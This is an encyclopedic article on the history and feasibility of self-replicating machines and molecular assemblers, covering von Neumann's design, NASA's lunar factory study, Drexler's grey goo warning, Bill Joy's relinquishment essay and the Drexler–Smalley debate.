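# Self-replicating nanotechnology and robots: the dispute over human extinction, benefit and relinquishment

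## Self-replicating machines and how they came to be feared

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, including the instructions for making further copies. Living cells do this. Engineers have wanted machines to do it since the middle of the twentieth century, because a factory that builds factories could make almost anything cheaply. Since the 1980s, technologists and futurists have argued about whether such machines could cause human extinction. The machines range from robots that build robots to bacterium-sized devices that would assemble things molecule by molecule.

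People feared self-replicating machines before anyone had designed one, and the early writers who imagined them did not have to explain how a machine would copy itself. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) find this fear in the Victorian writers Samuel Butler and George Eliot, who imagined that people were building their own successors, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Butler, and later the scientist J. D. Bernal, thought that people could probably keep control only by giving up developing technology altogether.

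### Von Neumann's automaton

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two old objections he had to overcome. The first was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A car plant can make cars, for example, but cars cannot make a car plant. The second was that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, and because that description is part of the machine, it must also contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

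Von Neumann's answer has four parts, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, label as follows:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates blueprints;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn;
- a blueprint, f(A + B + C), which describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it. The controller then starts the constructor, which follows the original blueprint to build a new A, B and C and attaches the duplicate to them. The result is a second (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). This avoids the regress because the machine copies the blueprint directly, so the blueprint does not have to describe itself.

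The blueprint can also describe any other device, D. The constructor then builds D along with the other three parts, and the copier passes on the longer blueprint, so every later generation has D as well. If D makes solar panels, the result is a self-copying solar panel factory. Offspring also inherit accidental changes to the blueprint, so the line of machines can evolve. Von Neumann wanted machines that could build other devices as well as copies of themselves, and that could grow more complex over the generations. He dismissed crystals, which also copy themselves in a sense, as trivial. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in the cell, where ribosomes act as the constructor, DNA polymerase as the copier and DNA as the blueprint.

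Von Neumann's omissions matter just as much for the later dispute. In his informal picture, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against its instruction tape, throws it back if it is the wrong one and tries again. The parts are supplied ready-made and in the right kinds. The design also has no provision for fuel or repair, as Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality*. The only version he worked out in detail is a pattern on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A single machine with its tape fills about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. He therefore showed that self-replication involves no contradiction, but not that a machine can do it with rock and sunlight.

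### A factory on the Moon

NASA took up the idea of self-replicating machines that use rock and sunlight. In 1979 a working group at a NASA workshop imagined making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery and about $1 billion. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take an ordinary factory 6,000 years, but fewer than 20 if the factory also built copies of itself. That September, Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, told an audience in San Francisco that engineers could develop such a machine in a decade or so.

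The leaders of NASA's 1980 summer study at Santa Clara preferred to avoid self-replicating machines because the topic was so controversial. Frosch came in the third week and insisted on it, so four members formed their own team. One of them was Robert Freitas, who later wrote much of the technical literature on replicators. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the moon that would grow and copy itself from lunar materials. They planned to develop it in three stages, each relying less on the free parts that von Neumann had assumed. Robot arms would first assemble a computer and more robot arms from ready-made modules, then do the same from small components such as gears and chips. Finally, they would build the machines that make the components.

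NASA's incoming leadership declined to fund any of it. Frosch's decade ended in 1989, and about thirty years later Taylor and Dorin observed that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines that early proponents envisioned.

### Assemblers

The physicist Richard Feynman argued in a 1959 talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", that no law of physics forbids arranging matter atom by atom. He suggested using machines to build smaller machines, which would build still smaller ones. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed starting with chemistry in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that chemists could learn to design proteins as machine parts and use the first crude molecular machines to build better ones.

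Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized the idea of an "assembler", a nanoscale device that would build structures by placing reactive molecules one at a time. An assembler general enough to build almost anything could build another assembler, making it a cell-sized version of von Neumann's constructor. Drexler also warned that runaway replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves, a scenario later writers call grey goo.

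### One machine, thirty days

Doubling makes these schemes both attractive and alarming. If one machine makes one copy of itself a day, and every copy does the same, there will be 2ⁿ machines after *n* days. That is 2 after one day, 1,024 after ten, about a million after twenty, and 1,073,741,824 after thirty. A conventional factory making one machine a day would produce thirty in the same thirty days.

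If the number of machines doubles every day, an engineer who builds one will have about a billion after 30 days. Anyone trying to stop the process will care more about the timing. On day 23 there are about 8.4 million machines, less than one per cent of the final number, and half of the final billion appear on the last day. A problem that looks small a week before the end can therefore grow too large to contain before anyone has agreed on a response.

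One copy a day is only a convenient assumption, though. Planners at workshops on lunar factories between 1978 and 1980 assumed a doubling time of 90 days, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and at that pace thirty doublings take more than seven years. The copies also need material. A billion one-kilogram machines would weigh about a million tonnes, and the doubling stops when the scarcest ingredient runs out.

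In a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. He thought it would permanently solve humanity's economic problems if people used it wisely, but that unwise use would be "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

### How Bill Joy came to write his essay

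For years such worries stayed mostly among enthusiasts and novelists. Bill Joy, a computer engineer, brought them to a general readership with his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy had built much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and cofounded Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. His essay also recounts how he grew frightened.

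Joy's concern began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after a technology conference. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would merge with robots. Joy had considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record, and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was most troubled by a passage describing two possible futures. In one, people hand more and more decisions to machines until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a tiny elite controls the machines and has no further use for everybody else. Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski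 criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Joy started showing the passage to friends to see how they reacted. Around the same time he read *Robot* by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to outcompete and eventually succeed human beings. When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his worries, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

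Joy took the idea of self-replication from nanotechnology. It plays no part in Kaczynski's passage, and in the lines that Joy quotes from Moravec the mechanism is economic competition. Joy had admired Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s for its promise of cheap goods and cures for almost any disease, but lost interest when physicists persuaded him that the technology might never work. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, circuits whose elements are single molecules, had become practical. Joy reread the book, was dismayed at how much of the section on dangers he had forgotten, and judged that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. This was a large inference from that evidence, because a molecule can switch a current without being able to build anything, including a copy of itself.

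Joy's own contribution was to group genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) because their products would be able to copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons, he argued, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone might be enough for GNR. In Casey Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he compared an engineered replicator to influenza, which makes more of itself in each new host, and a self-copying robot to a wild species such as the rabbit. The harm can go far beyond the first act, which may be an honest mistake. He concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous of this research.

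The essay drew immediate attention. The Register, a British technology news site, called it a landmark and "scary stuff" in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, but was unconvinced by most of it. Joy had cited a peptide that catalyses its own formation as a hint that self-replication might be more common than anyone thought; the site's reviewer saw a huge gap between such a peptide and a machine. Freitas and Merkle later replied more calmly that people have always lived with replicators, from horses to bacteria, and have managed the risks. This is a fair answer to anyone alarmed by the word "replicator" alone, but a weaker one to Drexler's warning, which concerned replicators with abilities that no organism has.

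### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Writers on replicators have often shifted between asking whether they could kill everyone and asking the much broader question of whether they could do terrible harm. Human extinction means that no human beings are left. The wider term, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom mentions that he first presented his classification at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology.

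In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) grades risks by how many people they threaten, how badly each would suffer, and how probable the outcome is. He calls a risk existential when it is both global and terminal, meaning it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide recession or a world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same test, a replicator outbreak that killed a billion people and then died out would be an endurable catastrophe.

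*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes this bar as needlessly high because it treats mass suffering on a planetary scale as less important. Bostrom had written that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. The criticism has weight as a point about what deserves attention, but the high bar is right for a dispute over extinction, because an argument that replicators would be dreadful does not establish that they would kill everyone.

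An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction, if people survive for ever under conditions that close off everything they could have become. If robots replaced human beings and then flourished, humans would be extinct but "Earth-originating intelligent life" would carry on. Moravec describes roughly this future, and whether it counts as a disaster depends on whether one regards the robots as heirs.

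Bostrom's probabilities also depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could yet be certain. On that view, a replicator scenario that nobody has shown to be physically possible can still deserve precautions until someone shows that it is impossible.

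### The three questions in dispute

Drexler says such machines can be built, and so do Freitas and his coauthor Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who turned to molecular manufacturing. Their best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. Smalley held that a Drexler-style assembler could not work.

Joy and Bostrom think self-replicating machines might kill everyone. Whether they could depends on the kind of machine, since a microscopic forager, a weapon and a robot economy would do damage in different ways.

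**Should people give up the research?** Joy argued that they should. Kurzweil, who shares much of his forecast, disagreed, as did Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to extend human lives and abilities. Someone who thinks replicators are both feasible and deadly may still oppose a ban, arguing that it would leave the work to whoever ignores it.

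## What a machine needs in order to copy itself in the wild

A bacterium can multiply out of control because it copies itself and finds its own materials, whereas a hammer and tongs can make a second set only when a blacksmith uses them. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Eric Drexler relied on this difference to argue that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that live like bacteria, and that nobody would build such a machine by accident.

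### Three grades of copying

A blacksmith's tools are an autoproductive system, which means that people can use them to make a duplicate set, but only with outside instructions, materials or labour. The smith supplies the iron, the skill and the labour.

Some machines could copy themselves from their own instructions, but only in an environment that people have prepared. One of Phoenix and Drexler's examples is an assembler in a vat of suitable chemicals. It could keep doubling until the chemicals ran out, but would stop if somebody tipped it onto the ground. Another is the Morris worm, a program that the graduate student Robert Morris released onto the internet in 1988. It spread between computers without help, but people had already built, powered and connected them. A prepared environment can therefore be very large, and a replicator can spread uncontrolled within it.

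A free-range replicator finds its own materials and energy and multiplies in an unstructured environment. Bacteria do this in ponds and soil, but no machine does.

These grades describe a machine together with its surroundings. Hod Lipson, an engineer then at Cornell University, and his student Bryant Adams observed that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. Lipson regards self-replication as a continuum, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). We therefore learn little from a report that a robot has copied itself unless we know what its makers supplied.

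### What a free-range replicator has to carry

In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology lists five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package: control, metabolism, fabrication, mobility and a shell. It would also need an energy supply.

For control, the machine needs a complete description of itself and a computer that can read it. Like von Neumann's automaton, it must also pass on a copy of the description. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that its offspring could not reproduce without one. Storing the description may be fairly easy. Freitas and Merkle say that the description of a self-replicating system often takes less than a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes.

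Metabolism is probably much harder. An assembler in a vat would receive a few pure compounds and could have one reaction for each. A spoonful of soil contains clay, water, salts, cellulose and many other substances. The machine would have to break the useful ones down into simple feedstock and get rid of the rest without fouling its working parts. Only then could it fabricate new machinery from the feedstock. Its energy would have to come from sunlight or from the food itself.

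The shell would have to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light while still letting food in. The machine would also have to move, because otherwise it and its copies would soon use up the food within reach. Drifting on the wind might be enough.

Each of these abilities also makes copying harder, because the machine has to build the equipment for it in every copy.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

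A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply without outside help. The NASA team that designed the lunar factory divided the problem into three questions, which Freitas and Merkle repeat: can the system make every kind of part, can it make enough of each, and can it make them fast enough? The designers fill any gap by adding another machine, but its parts may need yet more machines. *Are self replicating machines feasible* likewise requires a self-replicating factory to make all its components and all the tools for making them.

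Early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable for particular products. Engineers call the parts that must still come from outside "vitamin parts". Microchips are the main example, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

High closure saves a lot of shipping. If a factory makes a fraction *c* of its own mass (its closure), each tonne of imported parts supports 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of new factory. That is 25 tonnes at 96 per cent closure and 100 tonnes at 99 per cent.

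A single part that a robot cannot make for itself can prevent runaway replication. Suppose that a robot can make everything except one chip, that its population could otherwise double every day, and that a supplier ships 1,000 chips a day. After thirty days there can be only about 30,000 new robots, compared with about a billion if doubling were unrestricted. Growth stops when the shipments stop, so the robot's makers can keep control of it through the chip supply.

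But the missing part restrains the machine only if the environment does not provide it. Humans cannot make vitamin C, as Freitas and Merkle note, yet we have spread across the planet because we can eat food that contains it. Similarly, a robot that needed old microchips could multiply in a scrapyard as long as the scrap lasted.

Closure might also be easier for very small machines. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product and would need 24 days to process its own mass in chips. Drexler's manipulator arm for molecular manufacturing has about four million atoms in some 50 parts. At its intended rate of a million atoms a second, it would place its own mass in about four seconds. Drexler's critics deny that the arm would work. If it did, the obstacle that has kept large machines dependent on people would be much weaker at the molecular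 scale.

### Could a runaway happen by accident?

By 2004 Drexler had replaced the bacterium-sized assembler of his 1986 book with a different design. Two press releases from that year explain his reasoning: the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, which reprints the paper's abstract, and *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*.

1. The efficient way to make things molecule by molecule is a nanofactory, a fixed machine about the size of a desktop printer. Simple arms work together as on an assembly line, with purified feedstock and a stream of instructions arriving from outside. Giving every tiny robot its own computer, chemical plant and means of travel would be wasteful.
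2. A nanofactory therefore lacks the parts it would need to run away. An arm that somebody pulls out of it is as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.
3. A malfunction can break a machine, but it will not equip the machine to move about and digest leaves.
4. A runaway replicator could therefore come only from what Phoenix called "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident".

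The efficiency claim is plausible, and it does not rule out exponential growth. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's proposed desktop factory, which would weigh about one kilogram, could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components. After a day of doubling, there would be nearly 17 million factories, weighing about 17,000 tonnes. But someone would have to deliver at least that much purified feedstock, so the owner would notice the factories multiplying.

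Customers also pay for things other than efficiency, most clearly in space, where supplies from Earth are so expensive. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* argues that self-replicating machines could make projects such as asteroid exploitation affordable, and a buyer there would want a machine that lives off local rock. That ability would not let the machine digest plants, but its designers would have solved much of the rest of the problem of copying itself in the wild.

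The incentive to build a self-sufficient machine is weaker on Earth. In *RepRap*, a paper on a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) ask why anyone would design a machine to live alone on minerals when almost every living species depends on others. Still, some autonomy could make a product more useful. For example, a machine for cleaning up oil spills could run on the oil and build its own replacements.

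The military case for autonomy looks poor. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology judged that grey goo has essentially no military or commercial value, and Phoenix and Drexler expected weapons builders to prefer devices that do not replicate. But the Center thought grey goo could be used for blackmail, and worried about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle concede that somebody may still build a machine that is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary. The first premise is therefore a forecast about what most builders will want, and cannot cover all of them.

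Mutation is the obvious challenge to the third premise, since living things have evolved abilities that their ancestors lacked. Whether a machine could do the same depends on where its instructions are stored. In von Neumann's design, the offspring inherits the blueprint along with any errors in it. If a nanofactory instead receives its instructions from an outside computer, a transmission error spoils only one product. That product has no blueprint to pass on, and the computer sends the correct instructions again for the next one. Errors therefore do not build up over generations, and natural selection has no inherited variation to act on.

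An assembler that carries its own blueprint could in principle evolve to survive in the wild, but it would have to change a great deal. In a vat of pure chemicals, a partial digestive system is useless and slows down copying, so selection would tend to remove it. Evolution might be easier if the feedstock were sometimes impure, because an assembler that tolerated slightly dirtier chemicals would then have an advantage, as would a descendant that tolerated even dirtier ones. The Foresight Guidelines, proposed safety rules that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, call for encrypting the blueprint to prevent this. A small error in an unencrypted blueprint usually produces a slightly different machine, which may work, but with suitable encryption the same error scrambles the whole blueprint and the copy fails. Encryption only prevents evolution in machines whose builders use it.

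People can also design changes that mutation does not produce. Jones and colleagues wanted their printer to evolve by artificial selection, as wolves did into Labradors, with users posting improved designs for others to adopt. Engineers could add foraging, then mobility, then a more varied diet, each for a sensible reason, without anybody intending to make a runaway replicator.

Phoenix and Drexler make a good case that nobody will accidentally build a free-range replicator while trying to build a nanofactory. They do not show that somebody who builds one deliberately will keep control of it, and losing control would also be an accident. Morris wrote his worm on purpose, but it multiplied much faster than he intended and disabled computers across the network. The paper recommends that governments prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, which makes sense only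 if somebody might build one.

### What laboratory replicators have done

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet made an artificial machine that copies itself from raw materials without help. The robots that have come closest to copying themselves since then still start with finished modules.

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes the best-known example, robots that the three built with Lipson from cubes about four inches wide. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal, had electromagnets on its faces, and contained the complete program for replication. A stack of four cubes bent over, set its top cube on the table, and then picked up more cubes and added them to the new stack. The new robot helped by standing itself up. The process took about two and a half minutes, according to the figure caption that pmokeefe (2005) reproduces in *Robotics*,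 and people intervened only to refill two feeding stations. The table supplied the electricity. A robot in the wild would have no feeding stations to supply its parts, and *Machines making other machines* (2005) reports that engineers at MIT were already working on replication from parts that turn up at random.

The 2005 robots from Lipson's group did their own copying but depended on feeding stations and a powered table. The group, now at Columbia University, has since built robots that need neither, but a person makes all the decisions about where they go and what they pick up. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes modules with their own batteries, motors and microcontrollers that join magnetically. An operator drove a five-module "seal" to five spare modules scattered nearby. The seal collected them one by one, the new modules folded into a second seal, and the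 two robots pulled apart. A three-module "trilobite" did the same. The team reports one success with each design and has not tested whether the offspring can reproduce.

In *Robot Metabolism*, a related Columbia project on growth, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built bar-shaped robots that join into larger ones. Six bars formed a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh as a walking stick and then moved at least 66 per cent faster down a slope. Operators also controlled these robots from a keyboard. The team describes adding bars as consuming material from the environment, but the only material is more robot bars.

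RepRap is a printer that can make parts but cannot assemble them. It produces 13 per cent of its own parts by count, or 48 per cent excluding nuts, bolts and washers. The project's website has claimed 70 per cent, while noting that even planned versions would not make their own chips. In May 2008 a RepRap at Bath University became the first to have a working child. People assembled the child from parts its parent had printed and parts they had bought, and it then printed its own timing-belt tensioner in about 20 minutes.

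The printers multiplied quickly despite this modest degree of closure. Jones and colleagues estimate that four machines at the start of 2008 had become about 4,500 two and a half years later, or one doubling every three months. Some of the 4,500 were related printers that cannot copy themselves, and the team could not tell how many. People bought the motors and tightened the bolts because they wanted what the printer could make. The team compared its users to bees, which help clover reproduce in exchange for nectar. A machine with very little autonomy can therefore multiply quickly if people find it useful, though they can also stop helping it reproduce.

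At the molecular scale, researchers from New York University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have made DNA structures that assemble copies of themselves. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported in *Pieces of DNA turn into nanorobots* (in Persian) that each structure consists of four DNA strands and is about 100 nanometres wide. It holds other pieces of DNA in place while ultraviolet light bonds them together. The experimenters supply the pieces and the light, and control the process by changing the temperature. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, planned tiny robotic arms that would assemble more arms. Freitas and Merkle note that these too would get their parts, power and control signals from outside.

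Xenobots need less supervision than any of these machines. They are clumps of frog cells about a millimetre across. Brown (2021) announced in *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* that they could make more of themselves. They swim around a dish without being steered and push loose cells into piles, which after a few days become new xenobots that can do the same. A supercomputer searched for a better parent shape and found one that looks like Pac-Man. Xenobots of this shape produced descendants as far as great-great-grandchildren, according to TRT World's *No cause for concern*. However, the loose cells they collect come from frogs and are already alive, with a working metabolism.

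## Whether molecular assemblers can be built

A nanofactory and a microscopic free-range replicator would both depend on mechanosynthesis, Drexler's term for chemistry that a machine guides by position. The machine would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and press the two together until they bonded. If this works for only a handful of reactions, nobody will be able to build a general assembler, including the runaway kind Drexler warned about.

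### Chemistry by position

Molecules in a flask collide at random. Chemists choose the ingredients, temperature and solvent so that most collisions give the product they want, but a molecule with ten similar sites may react at any of them. An assembler would keep the reactive molecule away from every site except one. Freitas and Merkle compare it to an industrial robot that controls where and when each reaction happens.

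Placing a fragment of carbon would go roughly like this:

1. The machine takes a tool, which is a rigid molecule with a reactive fragment at its tip.
2. It moves the tip over the chosen site and pushes until the fragment bonds to the workpiece. The fragment now has a bond at each end.
3. It pulls the tool back until one of the bonds breaks.

When the tool pulls away, the fragment stays on the workpiece if its bond to the tool breaks. If its bond to the workpiece breaks instead, the tool carries the fragment away, leaving the workpiece unchanged. The tool may also tear an atom out of the workpiece. Much of tool design therefore involves choosing bonds of the right strength.

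Under Drexler's 1986 definition, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, assemblers would bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern".

### The argument from biology

Cells already contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand encodes, so the same ribosome can make thousands of different proteins from different strands. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler 1981) relied on these machines in its plan for designing proteins as machine parts.

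Ribosomes also suggest how the first assembler could be built without another assembler. More than fifty different proteins will come together into a working ribosome in a test tube, because their surfaces fit and attract one another. Drexler expected the designed proteins to assemble themselves into a first machine in the same way.

In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler replied that engineers need only some proteins to fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. That calculation doesn't show how to find one, but he was right that new proteins could be designed. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so by computer.

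Drexler acknowledged that the analogy is limited, because ribosomes work in water at moderate temperatures and only make chains of amino acids. He therefore wanted protein machines to build a second generation of machines from rigid, densely bonded materials. These machines could work in a vacuum and handle much more reactive chemicals. Ribosomes show that the first generation is possible, but no cell contains anything like the second-generation machines.

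Drexler answered that evolution can only produce what it can reach in small steps. Animals evolved skeletons of bone rather than graphite composite, but that doesn't make graphite composite a worse material. This is a good reason not to count the absence of such machines in nature against them, but it doesn't show that they would work.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Smalley made his best-known attack in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001. He asked how soon we would see Drexler's nanometre-scale robots and replied, "The simple answer is never."

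In the extracts that Finney (2001) posted online, Smalley starts from the fact that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby as well as the two it joins. A robot arm inserting one atom would have to control the neighbouring atoms too, and Smalley supposed that each would need its own arm. The arms would not all fit, because they are made of atoms themselves and the site is only about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom bonds to the arm carrying it, so the arm often cannot release it in the right place.

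Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduces the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place, so it would not need the extra arms. It would not have to avoid stickiness either, since the fragment attaches to the workpiece by bonding. A drawing printed with the letters shows one of his designs, in which a tool bonds carbon to a workpiece, twists 90 degrees to break one bond and then pulls to break another.

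Drexler called Smalley's picture of assemblers with atom-gripping fingers a straw man. That was fair with regard to Drexler's own technical papers, but his supporters had spread a cruder picture. For example, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who was sympathetic to the technology, described machines that would "seize individual atoms using selectively sticky manipulator arms" in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003).

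Smalley accepted the correction about atoms but thought that molecules would be just as troublesome, because each contains several atoms that might end up in the wrong place. He agreed that assemblers could do precise chemistry if they were "like enzymes and ribosomes", as Drexler's letter had put it. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that water destroys, and biology has never made steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked how such a machine could make a laser or a computer memory. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

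Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by ordinary reactions, and a machine would add control over where molecules meet. It would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they reached the right spot. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designers would change the tool or the conditions, or build something else. He expected well-chosen steps to run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer switches bits.

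Smalley still disagreed, writing that you cannot make two molecules react as you wish by pushing them together, any more than you can make a boy and a girl fall in love that way. All the molecules' atoms shift at once as they react, while a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably under such crude control.

Smalley was wrong that controlled synthesis needs water, since diamond grows from hot gas with no liquid involved. Six months later, in a letter that appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim. Smalley's point about the short list of reactions was much stronger. Drexler could answer it only with calculations, and an assembler needs many reactions because it has to make every part of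 every tool it uses.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and he soon got something close to one when Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture things. In self-assembly, parts come together without guidance, as water molecules do in a snowflake. The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concludes that self-assembly works for materials and fairly simple devices. But self-assembly has no mechanism for correcting errors, so beyond some number of parts almost every product will have a defect.

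The committee then considered the broader question of machines that build complex products with molecular precision. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science but found them hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. Calculations were possible, it said, but the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

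That wording leaves open whether assemblers are feasible. So does the committee's comparison of the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to present-day studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space about forty years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator.

The National Academies report's most useful observation is that a computer model can show that a structure would hold together once it existed, but not how to build it. Drexler's designs required tools that nobody could make. The committee therefore recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute announced this under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline is accurate but generous, since the recommendation also meant that theory alone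 should no longer receive funding.

### How nanotechnology parted from assemblers

A lot of money depended on what the public thought nanotechnology was. According to Reynolds, Congress had passed a bill by November 2003 authorizing nearly $3.7 billion for research under that name. Smalley had campaigned for a national programme and feared that talk of runaway machines would turn people against it. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote to Drexler, citing the best thirty of several hundred essays that Houston schoolchildren had written before one of his talks. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

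In June 2004, Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that efforts to separate ordinary nanoscale research from grey goo had led to "false scientific denials of the original concepts". He still believed he had been right to describe the danger, but wished he had chosen a less catchy name. The New Atlantis (2004), an American journal of technology and society, agreed with him about the science, saying that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his proposals. In another article, the journal noted that senators had praised nanotechnology as building "atom by atom", but virtually all the federal money had gone to much more mundane work.

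According to researchers in the field, the word "nanotechnology" had come to cover far more than Drexler's proposal. MIT Technology Review described a growing number of scientists who shared Smalley's conviction that controlling materials down to a few atoms would transform computing and medicine. Smalley ran a new $33 million centre at Rice University. A chemist developing a drug-delivery particle had no reason to take a side on assemblers. Drexler had also accepted the change and had begun calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

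This explains most of the funding decisions, because funders prefer experiments that somebody can do next year. Smalley had other reasons for going further and declaring assemblers impossible. He believed his chemical arguments, but he also openly wanted to calm people down. Drexler warned him that false reassurance would fail and expose his colleagues to a backlash. Smalley's claim would also have served the public poorly if it had discouraged anyone from preparing for a machine that later turned out to work.

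### What researchers can build in 2026

The breakthrough that Joy thought quite likely by 2020 did not happen. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease. More than halfway through the decade, it has provided none. However, researchers can remove and place atoms one at a time on a silicon crystal. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues reported in *Physical Review Letters* that they had done this by mechanical force alone, and since the end of 2025 a company has reported doing it with purpose-built molecular tools.

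The established method uses electricity. Researchers cover silicon with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick, which makes the surface unreactive. They then hold the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope over it and apply 3 to 8 volts to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms (*Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data*, 2025). A gas is then added, such as phosphine, which reacts only at the bare spots and leaves phosphorus atoms there. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) describes this method as still the only atomic-resolution fabrication tool for silicon surfaces, thirty years after its invention. Teams use it to make parts for quantum computers.

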